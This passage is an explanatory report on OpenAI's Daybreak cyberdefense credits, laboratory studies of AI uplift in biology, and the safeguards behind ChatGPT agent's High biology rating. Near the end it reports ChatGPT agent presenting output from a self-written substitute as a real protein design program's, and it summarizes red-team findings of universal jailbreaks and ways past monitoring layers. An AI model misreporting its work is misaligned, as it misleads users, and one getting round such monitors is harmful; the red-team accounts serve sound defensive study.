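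OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced the program to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). The program followed the Hugging Face breach in July, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) covered the two together.

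The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products rather than cash, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* pointed out. OpenAI wants recipients to use it within six months, which would mean spending more than $5 million a day. That is a lot for organizations that qualify partly because they have few security staff. The announcement does not give a breakdown between credits, training and other support, and according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, filling in the form does not guarantee funding or access.

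OpenAI seems to recognize that credits alone won't be enough. It started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of US public organizations with cybersecurity. The pilot gives a first group of public agencies and water systems access to Daybreak, along with training and hands-on help. OpenAI has also held meetings for utilities, and the companies represented at the second one together serve more than half of the US population.

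Before the program began, OpenAI had offered up to $1 million in API credits, Daybreak access and technical help to states and utilities affected by attacks on US water systems. It reported that teams used the support to check code, develop patches and confirm that the fixes worked, while the water systems kept running. It did not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

By early September, thousands of defenders in about 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak. Later that month, OpenAI extended access to Ukraine to help protect its critical infrastructure, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Gives Ukraine Daybreak AI Tools to Defend Critical Infrastructure* (2026). These figures show how widely Daybreak was used, but OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of the $1 billion recipients have used or how many flaws they have repaired with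 it.

### The case for arming defenders first

OpenAI expects other developers' models to reach similar abilities, so attackers will eventually have them whatever OpenAI does. The software that societies depend on already contains many undiscovered flaws, and attackers can't use the ones that defenders repair before attackers get strong models. Defenders should therefore get the best models early, during what OpenAI calls the "defender's window". In late August, more than 150 organizations joined OpenAI in calling for action before that window closes.

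The argument is plausible, and CAISI's work supports part of it, since CAISI used early access to GPT-5.3-Codex to find flaws that nobody had reported. But finding flaws early only helps if defenders also fix them early and the restricted models don't reach attackers.

#### Repairs are slower than discoveries

In August, OpenAI reported what it had found with GPT-5.6-Cyber:

| Software | Flaws found | Status in August 2026 |
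|---|---|---|
| V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser | 2 | Google had fixed the one that OpenAI named |
| A popular mobile operating system | At least 5 | OpenAI was working on disclosure and repair |
| A popular database | 3, all critical | OpenAI was working on disclosure and repair |
| The core of a popular operating system | More than 400 | OpenAI was working on disclosure and repair |

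OpenAI had found more than 400 flaws but could point to only one named repair. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the reporting process had just begun and developers often keep flaws secret until they have a fix. Still, a model can produce hundreds of findings much faster than a software team can check them, fix them and make sure nothing else breaks.

Users are not safe until they install a patch, and publishing it can help attackers. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks when given 41 known flaws in V8 and the code that fixed them. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because Astra had memorized some older flaws during training. But Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. An attacker with a model this capable could study a new patch and attack anyone who has not installed it. This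 is a particular problem for the small utilities and local governments that Daybreak is meant to help, since they often run old systems with few staff.

OpenAI has responded by working to automate repairs as well. In June it released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to help defenders patch flaws (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*). In September it published the design of its "Defense Factory", in which AI agents continuously look for flaws, confirm them and prepare tested fixes for review. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page also lists Patch the Planet, a project with Trail of Bits.

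These tools should help developers write patches faster. They do less to shorten the time people need to review the patches and install them on equipment that has to keep running. OpenAI could show whether its approach is working by publishing how many of the flaws it reports get fixed and how long the fixes take.

#### Vetted accounts can go wrong

A Daybreak account is valuable to a criminal because its models refuse fewer requests. An attacker could lie on the application, steal an approved user's account or recruit an employee. In February, OpenAI listed bad actors gaining trusted access as a remaining risk, and it tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that the checks will not prevent all misuse.

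OpenAI has responded by adding more checks. On 1 September, it began requiring hardware security keys for individual accounts. It also uses monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal declarations from users. Organizations that want GPT-6 Cyber must first pass a check of their security setup. These measures make a stolen password much less useful, but they offer less protection against a dishonest employee at an approved company, whose requests may look like normal work.

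Attackers may also be able to avoid vetting by tricking the public version of a model. Before GPT-5.3-Codex came out, outside testers spent 1,375 hours attacking its main monitor and found six "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeated it on every test request. UK AISI developed one in only about 10 hours, which worked on 78% of test requests within 200 attempts. OpenAI replied that such attacks take considerable effort and that it could still detect and ban the people behind them. It has since strengthened its safeguards, and Astra resists known jailbreaks much better than earlier models.

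Trusted users can also cause harm by accident, because a model with fewer safeguards may do something its user never asked for. In August, OpenAI strongly encouraged, but did not require, Daybreak customers who use its coding tool to turn on automatic review, which checks certain risky actions before the model takes them.

#### Recipients may become customers

Subsidized access is also a way for OpenAI to win business. A water utility that spends six months building its security work around Daybreak will have trained its staff on OpenAI's tools by the time the credits run out. The discount for US government bodies is similar in that it covers only Blue, and they pay the standard commercial price for Red. The Straits Times noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it another reason to show growing use of its products.

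UC Today raised the related concern that when companies rely on a restricted program for important defenses, the provider controls who gets access, what the safeguards block and whether the service continues. Daybreak's users have already experienced some of this control. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027 and has told customers to move to a newer model.

OpenAI has not answered this objection directly. Publishing the design of the Defense Factory helps a little, since other defenders can adapt it to their own systems. The free credits also have some lasting value despite the commercial motive, because a flaw that a utility repairs with them stays repaired after they expire. But OpenAI promotes Daybreak as continuous defense, with agents that keep scanning code and preparing patches. A utility that comes to rely on that service will eventually have to pay for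 it, find a replacement or go without.

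## Does a model help people do laboratory biology, and what did Los Alamos test?

In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The direct way to test this is to give some people a model, give others only the internet, and compare how well they do. Researchers call the difference "uplift". OpenAI published a study of this kind in January 2024, using written tasks. Los Alamos National Laboratory then ran one in a real laboratory with 10 people, and a research group called Active Site ran another with 153. In all three studies, people with a model did somewhat better on many measures, but no study showed a clear gain on its main measure.

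### The written test of January 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity company, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of an attack from the initial idea to release. Each task involved a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan.

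Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10. Accuracy measured whether the answer included the key steps, and completeness measured whether it included the details needed to carry them out. With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness, while students scored 0.25 higher on accuracy and 0.41 higher on completeness. GPT-4 did not make either group faster or more inventive.

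None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the many comparisons it had made across measures, tasks and groups. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one will look impressive by luck, so it is standard to require stronger evidence for each. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison. It also argued that, in safety testing, missing a real danger can do far more harm than a false alarm, which is a good reason not to read the result as reassurance.

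The larger gain for experts is hard to interpret. OpenAI gave them a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The experts may have gained more because their model was more helpful, rather than because they knew more biology. Both versions lacked tools such as web browsing, which could have made them more useful.

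Even a clear result would have revealed little about practical skill. A person can list every step of an experiment correctly and still contaminate the cells, measure a tiny volume wrongly, or fail to notice that a culture is dying. OpenAI acknowledged that its study did not test physical work. It also found dangerous instructions online more easily than it expected. Since bioterrorism has nonetheless been rare, OpenAI concluded that people were more likely held back by a lack of laboratory access and expertise than by a lack of information. If that is right, a model that only supplies information adds little to the danger, and it matters more whether models can help people acquire the skills.

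### What OpenAI and Los Alamos planned

In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it would study this question with the Bioscience Division at Los Alamos. President Biden had signed an executive order in October 2023 directing the Department of Energy's national laboratories to help evaluate advanced AI models, including their biological capabilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the project continued.

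The partners planned to use proxy tasks, which are harmless but require some of the same skills as dangerous work. OpenAI's three examples were transformation (putting foreign genetic material into an organism), cell culture (keeping cells alive and multiplying in the laboratory), and cell separation (for instance, by spinning cells in a centrifuge).

They also planned to use the vision and voice features of GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model at the time. A beginner who didn't know what a piece of equipment was called, or how to describe what was wrong with it, could point a camera at it and ask.

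OpenAI announced that the study would assess both experts and novices, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's release mentioned only experts. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) reported that the initial experiment would involve someone who might not be skilled in molecular biology. A study of experts would show whether AI makes trained scientists more productive, whereas OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices.

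### What Los Alamos found

Los Alamos published its results in December 2025. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of 10 laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five used the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT running o1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers.

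This study was smaller and simpler than the one OpenAI had announced, with no experts and only text communication with the model. While designing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, but volunteers found it distracting and mostly relied on the written instructions. This model also gave bad advice about equipment, and it told people to press a nonexistent red button so often that the researchers named this the "red-button" problem. They saw less of this with o1, although its answers were sometimes so long that they slowed people down.

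Participants had three days to insert a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, grow the bacteria, and make them produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Anyone who failed could try once more. The researchers then checked for proinsulin using mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass.

| | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first try | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
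| Finished within two tries | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

(The paper's text describes only one internet user as succeeding on the second try, but its totals and its table of individual results show two.)

The gap on the first try could easily be luck, though it looks large. If ChatGPT made no difference and the same four people would have finished in either group, dividing the 10 participants at random would still put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group 26% of the time. For each of the other two rows of the table, there would be a 50% chance of a gap in ChatGPT's favor at least as large as the one observed.

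The design also made any benefit from ChatGPT hard to see. A specialist helped participants who got stuck, regardless of group. Most of the internet users eventually finished, which left little room for the ChatGPT users to do better. The researchers concluded that the task did not separate the groups well enough and suggested making future tasks harder by limiting time or supplying mislabeled samples.

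Los Alamos described the results more confidently before it published them. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (July 2025) stated that the findings showed ways AI can raise novices' skills. In the published paper, Romero-Severson and colleagues claim only that their results are consistent with uplift and that measuring it would take more people, which is as much as the data support.

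The study was more useful for showing where a model's help fails. The volunteers' trouble with equipment led the researchers to consider a possible safeguard, in which a model would refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory machines. But students and legitimate researchers need the same instructions, so this safeguard would hinder their work.

Los Alamos paid for the study from its internal research fund. OpenAI provided access to its models and technical advice, and the paper lists no funding from the company. OpenAI therefore seems to have contributed mainly computing and staff time to its best-known partnership in biology.

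OpenAI has written little about the partnership since. Its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan published in June, mentions existing collaborations with national laboratories but does not name Los Alamos or report any results. In the plan, OpenAI promises to share high-level findings when this would not spread dangerous information. OpenAI does not appear to have published the comparison of experts and novices that it announced in 2024.

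### How many people does a study need?

A study needs far more than 10 people to detect a modest effect, especially when few participants succeed. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a difficult task with the internet, and that a model doubles this to 10%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With rates of 5% and 10%:

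n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 431

The study would need about 430 people per group, or 860 in total. The expected number of successes would then be about 22 without the model and 43 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With 75 people per group, the expected numbers would be only about four and eight. If a few people did unusually well or badly, that difference could disappear, and the researchers would report no significant effect even though the model had doubled the success rate.

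Larger effects can be detected with fewer people. If the true success rates at Los Alamos were 20% and 60%, the rates observed on the first try, the same formula gives about 20 people per group, four times as many as the laboratory had.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. In the summer of 2025, Active Site brought 153 people to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They turned off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

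The participants got goals rather than instructions. They had to work out a method, choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. Unlike at Los Alamos, no one could coach them. The tasks used harmless materials but together resembled the process of making a virus from a genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria, and producing a harmless virus.

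The people who judged the samples did not know which group had made them, and the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began. After the trial, the researchers lowered the standard for success in virus production because they had given participants too little DNA to meet the original one. They made this change before learning who was in which group.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

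The AI group did better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

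Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they registered in advance. It is still the best available estimate of the average effect, and it suggests a modest benefit.

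#### Why the trial was too small

Active Site had expected to need about 75 people per group because it expected a much larger effect, with 18.8% of internet users and 40.4% of AI users completing the core tasks. The tasks were far harder than its pilot tests had suggested. Given the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI raised success to about 12%, and a 73% chance if AI raised it to about 17%.

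The result still surprised people. Specialists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. METR (2026), a post by a co-author of the trial for a research organization that tests AI systems, reports that several people had since lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

They had good reason to, mainly because so few people in either group succeeded. Four of the 77 AI users succeeded, so their true success rate under these conditions is probably between 2% and 13%, well below the predicted 27%. The trial provides much weaker evidence about the ratio between the groups. The forecasters expected AI users to succeed 2.25 times as often as internet users, which is still within the trial's interval for that ratio.

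The trial also gives only a rough idea of what a real attacker could do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But its participants could work only during their sessions, and an attacker could take longer than eight weeks. The participants used models from 2025, and GPT-5 came out when the trial had about two weeks left.

#### How much uplift would be dangerous?

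In 2024, OpenAI admitted that nobody knew how much additional help would meaningfully increase the danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives one rough answer. Forecasters were asked what they would conclude if AI users succeeded five times as often in a future version of Active Site's trial, and they associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. Both of the trial's intervals end at about 2.6, so a fivefold effect is unlikely for the models of mid-2025. The link to outbreak risk is the forecasters' judgment rather than a measurement, but future results can be compared with it.

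#### Who paid for it

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. That is more than the entire initial fund of OpenAI's cybersecurity grant program, but less than the estimated $2.9 million cost of building LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions. The money came from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Staff from OpenAI and several of its competitors also helped with the design and operations. OpenAI supported this trial too, but indirectly and together with other companies.

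### Why test scores may not predict success at the bench

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialties. Participants in the Active Site trial could use o3, and most still failed. The gap between o3's test scores and the participants' results has several possible explanations, and how long it will last depends on which of them are right.

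Experts write the questions in such tests, using precise technical terms and including the relevant facts. A novice may not know which facts are relevant, recognize a wrong answer, or know what to ask next. A model can therefore do very well on the test and still be of limited use to a novice.

Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a sample sterile or tell whether cells look healthy. People usually gain this knowledge by watching and doing, and it is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think that the models were helping them less, while the internet users became more convinced that models would have helped.

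Some participants may not have made good use of the models. Four in ten AI users never uploaded a photograph, although one might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more practice with the same tools might not have helped much.

The models also gave bad advice, often suggesting the wrong sequences and materials in the DNA assembly task. AI users submitted their first requests for supplies sooner than internet users, but were no more likely to request the right ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presented an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had frequently been wrong, so a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. Models from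 2026 gave more accurate advice. One recommended the correct DNA fragments and assembly method where a model from mid-2025 had recommended the wrong ones.

This finding makes the trial less reassuring about current models. Better models can prevent the failures that came from bad advice, even if they don't necessarily improve people's manual skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The cell culture results partly support this, since more than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to culture cells within eight weeks.

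Bench trials are also too slow to guide most decisions about releasing a model. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. OpenAI had to classify ChatGPT agent in July 2025, midway through the trial, with benchmark scores but no laboratory results. Four leading models came out while the trial was running. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a longer delay. One expert at a 2025 meeting pointed out that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and tested models created in 2022.

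One response is to run large trials regularly and use them to check the faster tests. The post for METR proposes a trial about every six months. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using large human studies to find exactly where a model helps or misleads people, then turning those moments into tests that developers can run on every new model. Both ideas depend on whether companies can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem. OpenAI can do this with a model it runs on its own computers, but not with one that anyone can download.

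### A model that improves the experiment

*Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes OpenAI's next published laboratory study, done with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company in which OpenAI had invested. The aim this time was to find out whether GPT-5 could improve a common method for joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria.

In each round, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 changes to the joining step. Scientists tried them and reported the results, and GPT-5 used the best ones to plan the next round. After five rounds it had proposed 44 versions of this step, and it also proposed 13 versions of the step in which the bacteria take up the DNA. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA.

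Most of the gain came from a simple change in how the scientists prepared the bacteria, which alone improved results 36-fold. GPT-5 also proposed adding two proteins that, to OpenAI's knowledge, nobody had used together in this kind of method. This idea was more original but improved results only 2.6-fold, and OpenAI does not expect it to replace the standard method for most purposes. In the early rounds the scientists tested each version only once, and many of the best results shrank on repeat tests. They repeated the final experiments three times, so the overall improvement is more reliable.

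The study does not show that GPT-5 helps novices, because trained scientists did all the bench work. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much a good scientist without GPT-5 would have improved the method in the same number of attempts.

It is more relevant to the Critical threshold, which covers models that help experts create new threats or that control laboratory equipment without people. Red Queen Bio also worked with Robot on Rails to build a robot that could follow written instructions and had it carry out two versions of the procedure. The robot's runs showed nearly the same relative improvement as the scientists' but produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. In later work, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of making proteins.

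OpenAI's most recent tests also measure what a model can do by itself. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (OpenAI, November 2026) introduces 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw laboratory data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a Sequitur Research test of how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can complete alone. Such tests matter more as laboratories become more automated, but they cannot replace a comparison of people working with and without a model. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new comparison of that kind since it supported the Los Alamos study.

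### What the Virginia study will test

Stephen Turner, who wrote that account of the system card, is leading a new study at the University of Virginia. The Hewlett Foundation awarded $3.4 million in September 2026 to find out how well benchmark scores predict what people can do with a model, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

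Turner's team plans to recruit about 150 advanced undergraduates and first-year graduate students in fields such as biology. It will randomly assign them to write or correct laboratory instructions using either a leading AI model or a web search. Signature Science, a company working with the university, will score the instructions and then try to carry them out, without knowing which group wrote them. All the experiments will use harmless organisms and standard cells. The team will also test whether it can remove risky knowledge from a model without making the model less useful.

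This design addresses a weakness of OpenAI's 2024 study, in which experts graded written answers but nobody tried them in a laboratory. The same company will do all the bench work, which also separates the quality of a model's information from the skill of the person using it. If the instructions written with AI work more often, the model's advice must have been better.

The study will not show whether a beginner could follow those instructions, and its participants will already know more biology than the novices in OpenAI's definition of High. Its groups of about 75 are roughly as large as Active Site's, so the team could miss a modest difference in how often the instructions work, although it should be able to detect smaller differences with detailed scores than with a simple pass or fail. The announcement also does not give the number of models the team will test. Comparing benchmark scores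 with human performance requires several models of different ability, since one model would provide only one point of comparison.

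## Why was ChatGPT agent treated as highly capable in biology without proof?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, no laboratory trial had shown that an AI model could help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology anyway, which it had not done for any earlier product. It reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, that the new one was slightly better, and that the possible harm was too serious to wait for proof. The published tests are better evidence that OpenAI's recent models were near the threshold than that ChatGPT agent had crossed it.

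### The argument

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3, which OpenAI had released in April. It can also work through websites, run code and compile long research reports. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) contains an argument that comes down to four premises:

1. Earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High.
2. ChatGPT agent was a small improvement on them.
3. Improvements that look minor one at a time can together take a model across the threshold.
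4. A biological attack could do severe harm, so adding safeguards too late is worse than adding them too early.

OpenAI stated the first three directly and left the fourth mostly implicit. Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, was more explicit on social media, where he wrote that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). Barak also said biology worried the company more than nuclear weapons because the materials for a biological weapon are easier to get. Safety therefore depends more on how few people have the knowledge and laboratory skills, and a model could spread the knowledge.

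Small gains can add up unnoticed. Suppose a company gives every new model a 100-point exam, and the threshold for a dangerous model is 50. Each score could be wrong by 3 points in either direction. The company releases five models, which score 40, 43, 46, 49 and 52. The difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 4 points (3 × √2), so no model is clearly better than the one before it. If the company adds safeguards only after a clear jump from one model to the next, it will not add any, although the fifth model scored 12 points higher than the first and is probably above the threshold. Comparing the fifth score with the threshold would not settle whether the model is dangerous either, because its true score could be anywhere from 49 to 55.

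Real tests can also miss abilities a model has. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, because the same model might score higher with better prompts or tools.

The fourth premise determines how sure a company needs to be. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, L the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate research they block. The safeguards are worth having if:

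p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the possible harm is 100 times as great as the burden of taking precautions, a 1% chance of that harm is enough to justify them. OpenAI has not published figures like these, but by this reasoning, a lack of proof is a weak objection to its decision to treat the agent as highly capable.

The same reasoning applies to o3. If o3 was on the cusp, there was presumably some chance it had already crossed the threshold, yet OpenAI released it without treating it as High. The argument therefore justifies OpenAI's caution in July better than it explains why that caution didn't start earlier.

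### What the tests found

OpenAI ran many of its tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it had trained not to refuse requests. These tests measure what the model can do without the refusals of the public version.

Web access made the scores harder to interpret because a model could find answers online instead of working them out. OpenAI had reported that o3 with web access scored 43% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, just above the median expert's 42%. After OpenAI did more to keep leaked answers out of the test, o3 scored below the median expert.

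The main results for ChatGPT agent were as follows.

| Test | Who supplied it | Result | Does it support a High rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on five stages of an attack | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 with web access | Weakly |
| 350 questions on solving problems in virology experiments | SecureBio | No better than earlier models, all of which beat the human average of 40% | It suggests strong knowledge but no improvement |
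| 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory instructions | OpenAI, using a FutureHouse test | The best score of the models compared, but below the median expert's 42% | It suggests improvement, but not expert ability |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on know-how | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | Better than about 80% of experts with doctorates, but below the experts' consensus answers | Yes, but earlier models did as well |
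| Ten hard questions that require searching the literature | SecureBio | Four correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 | Yes |
| Attempts to design new biological threats | Signature Science | Experts rated no attempt Critical | It has little bearing on High |
| Three to five hours of use by each of seven experts | Experts invited by OpenAI | Average success of about 7.7 out of 10 | Yes for knowledge, less so for novices |

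Even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, beat the human average on the virology questions, and OpenAI had not treated it as High, so beating that average can't be enough for a High rating. In Signature Science's test, ChatGPT agent summarized published work on new threats well but did not give experts significant help in designing one. That result is a reason not to rate it Critical, but it is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT agent could help a novice make a known threat.

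#### Better research, not better biology

SecureBio's literature questions are the clearest sign of improvement. They came from a set that only a few highly experienced scientists could answer, and some required a fact from a single publication. But SecureBio used only ten questions, chosen because o3 usually got them wrong. If ChatGPT agent had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would still have gotten four or more right about 5% of the time.

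SecureBio also tested ChatGPT agent on 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed and that depended less on research, and it failed those too. It did worse than o3 on two other sets of questions, but the product had apparently changed during testing and was giving quick answers instead of searching at length.

The improvement therefore seems to have come from finding and combining information rather than from a deeper understanding of biology, but it could still be useful to an attacker. Two SecureBio virologists spent about 10 hours trying to get dangerous help from the model. They found it gave more accurate citations than earlier models, led them to obscure publications, and could handle background, experimental design and practical advice in one request.

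ChatGPT agent was less dependable at using specialized tools. When it failed to install a protein design program, it wrote its own substitute and presented the output as the real program's. An expert might notice the substitution, but a novice could waste weeks on the result.

#### Who would benefit most?

The seven experts' scores averaged 7.7, with a similar difference between types of task. They rated the model close to a specialist at answering questions and solving laboratory problems, but weaker at tasks that required it to take actions, partly because of technical faults.

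The experts expected the model to most benefit graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. A less experienced user, such as an undergraduate who knew some biology, would still need practical skills and good judgment. Some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. They worried most about a resourceful novice who kept trying despite such setbacks.

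This evidence fits a High rating poorly, because OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps novices. It is also opinion, since the experts were predicting how other people would do. The main result of the Active Site trial, published seven months later, is consistent with their caution.

### The safeguards

To design the safeguards that a High rating requires, OpenAI worked with outside biosecurity experts to trace how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. They looked for steps that an attacker could not skip, that different kinds of attackers would share, and that AI would be especially useful for.

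OpenAI prepared for both novices and experts misusing the model to create known threats. The High threshold describes only the novice case, but the outside experts considered expert misuse dangerous enough to guard against as well.

OpenAI then sorted biological content into three groups. "Weaponization" has almost no legitimate use. "High-risk dual use" is detailed help with designing, changing, growing or deploying something that can reproduce itself, which could serve a vaccine laboratory as well as an attacker. "Low-risk dual use" covers general scientific explanations. The safeguards work in layers:

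1. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponization requests and to give only general answers on high-risk dual-use topics.
2. A fast classifier checks every conversation for biology, including the user's messages, the model's use of tools and its final answers.
3. If it finds any, a second AI model decides which group the content belongs to and whether the user may see it.
4. Automated systems and human specialists look for suspicious accounts. OpenAI can ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.
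5. A response team fixes new weaknesses, which it looks for in social media posts, real conversations and reports from outside researchers.

OpenAI also planned a trusted access program for biodefense and the life sciences. Vetted customers would get detailed answers on dual-use topics, but help with weaponization would stay blocked. OpenAI later gave cyber defenders similar access.

#### How much did each layer catch?

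The trained model responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from red teamers with relevant doctorates, up from 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI did not treat as High. On a second set, which resembled the riskiest real requests, it responded safely 96.9% of the time. The biology classifier caught 96% of biological content. The second AI model caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a deliberately hard test. More than a third of what it flagged was acceptable, so legitimate biologists would sometimes lose answers they should have received.

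These figures allow a rough estimate of how the layers work together. If the layers failed independently, the chance that a difficult prompt would get past all of them would be:

0.121 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%

At that rate, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. The real figure could be higher, because a prompt that tricks one AI model may well trick another. But one unsafe answer is not enough to make a weapon. OpenAI expected an attacker to need the model's help over weeks or months, so it concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks and on banning people who kept trying.

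### Who tested the safeguards?

Since OpenAI was now relying on its safeguards to make a model safe, it needed people outside the company to attack them. Sixteen experienced red teamers with relevant doctorates submitted 179 sets of conversations, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI reported that it had either fixed the problem in each case or decided on review that the content was acceptable, but it did not say how many cases fell into each group. The red teamers also found 25 cases in which the model seemed too cautious.

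FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the system. It found three ways past some of the layers of defense, but none past all of them. FAR.AI concluded that ChatGPT agent appeared more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. It also warned that the defenses relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system.

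UK AISI uncovered more serious problems. Over four rounds of testing, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. It had help that a criminal would not have, including OpenAI's written policies and the reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI fixed all seven and planned to give UK AISI the updated system for more testing. CAISI also had early access, but OpenAI did not report separate findings from it.

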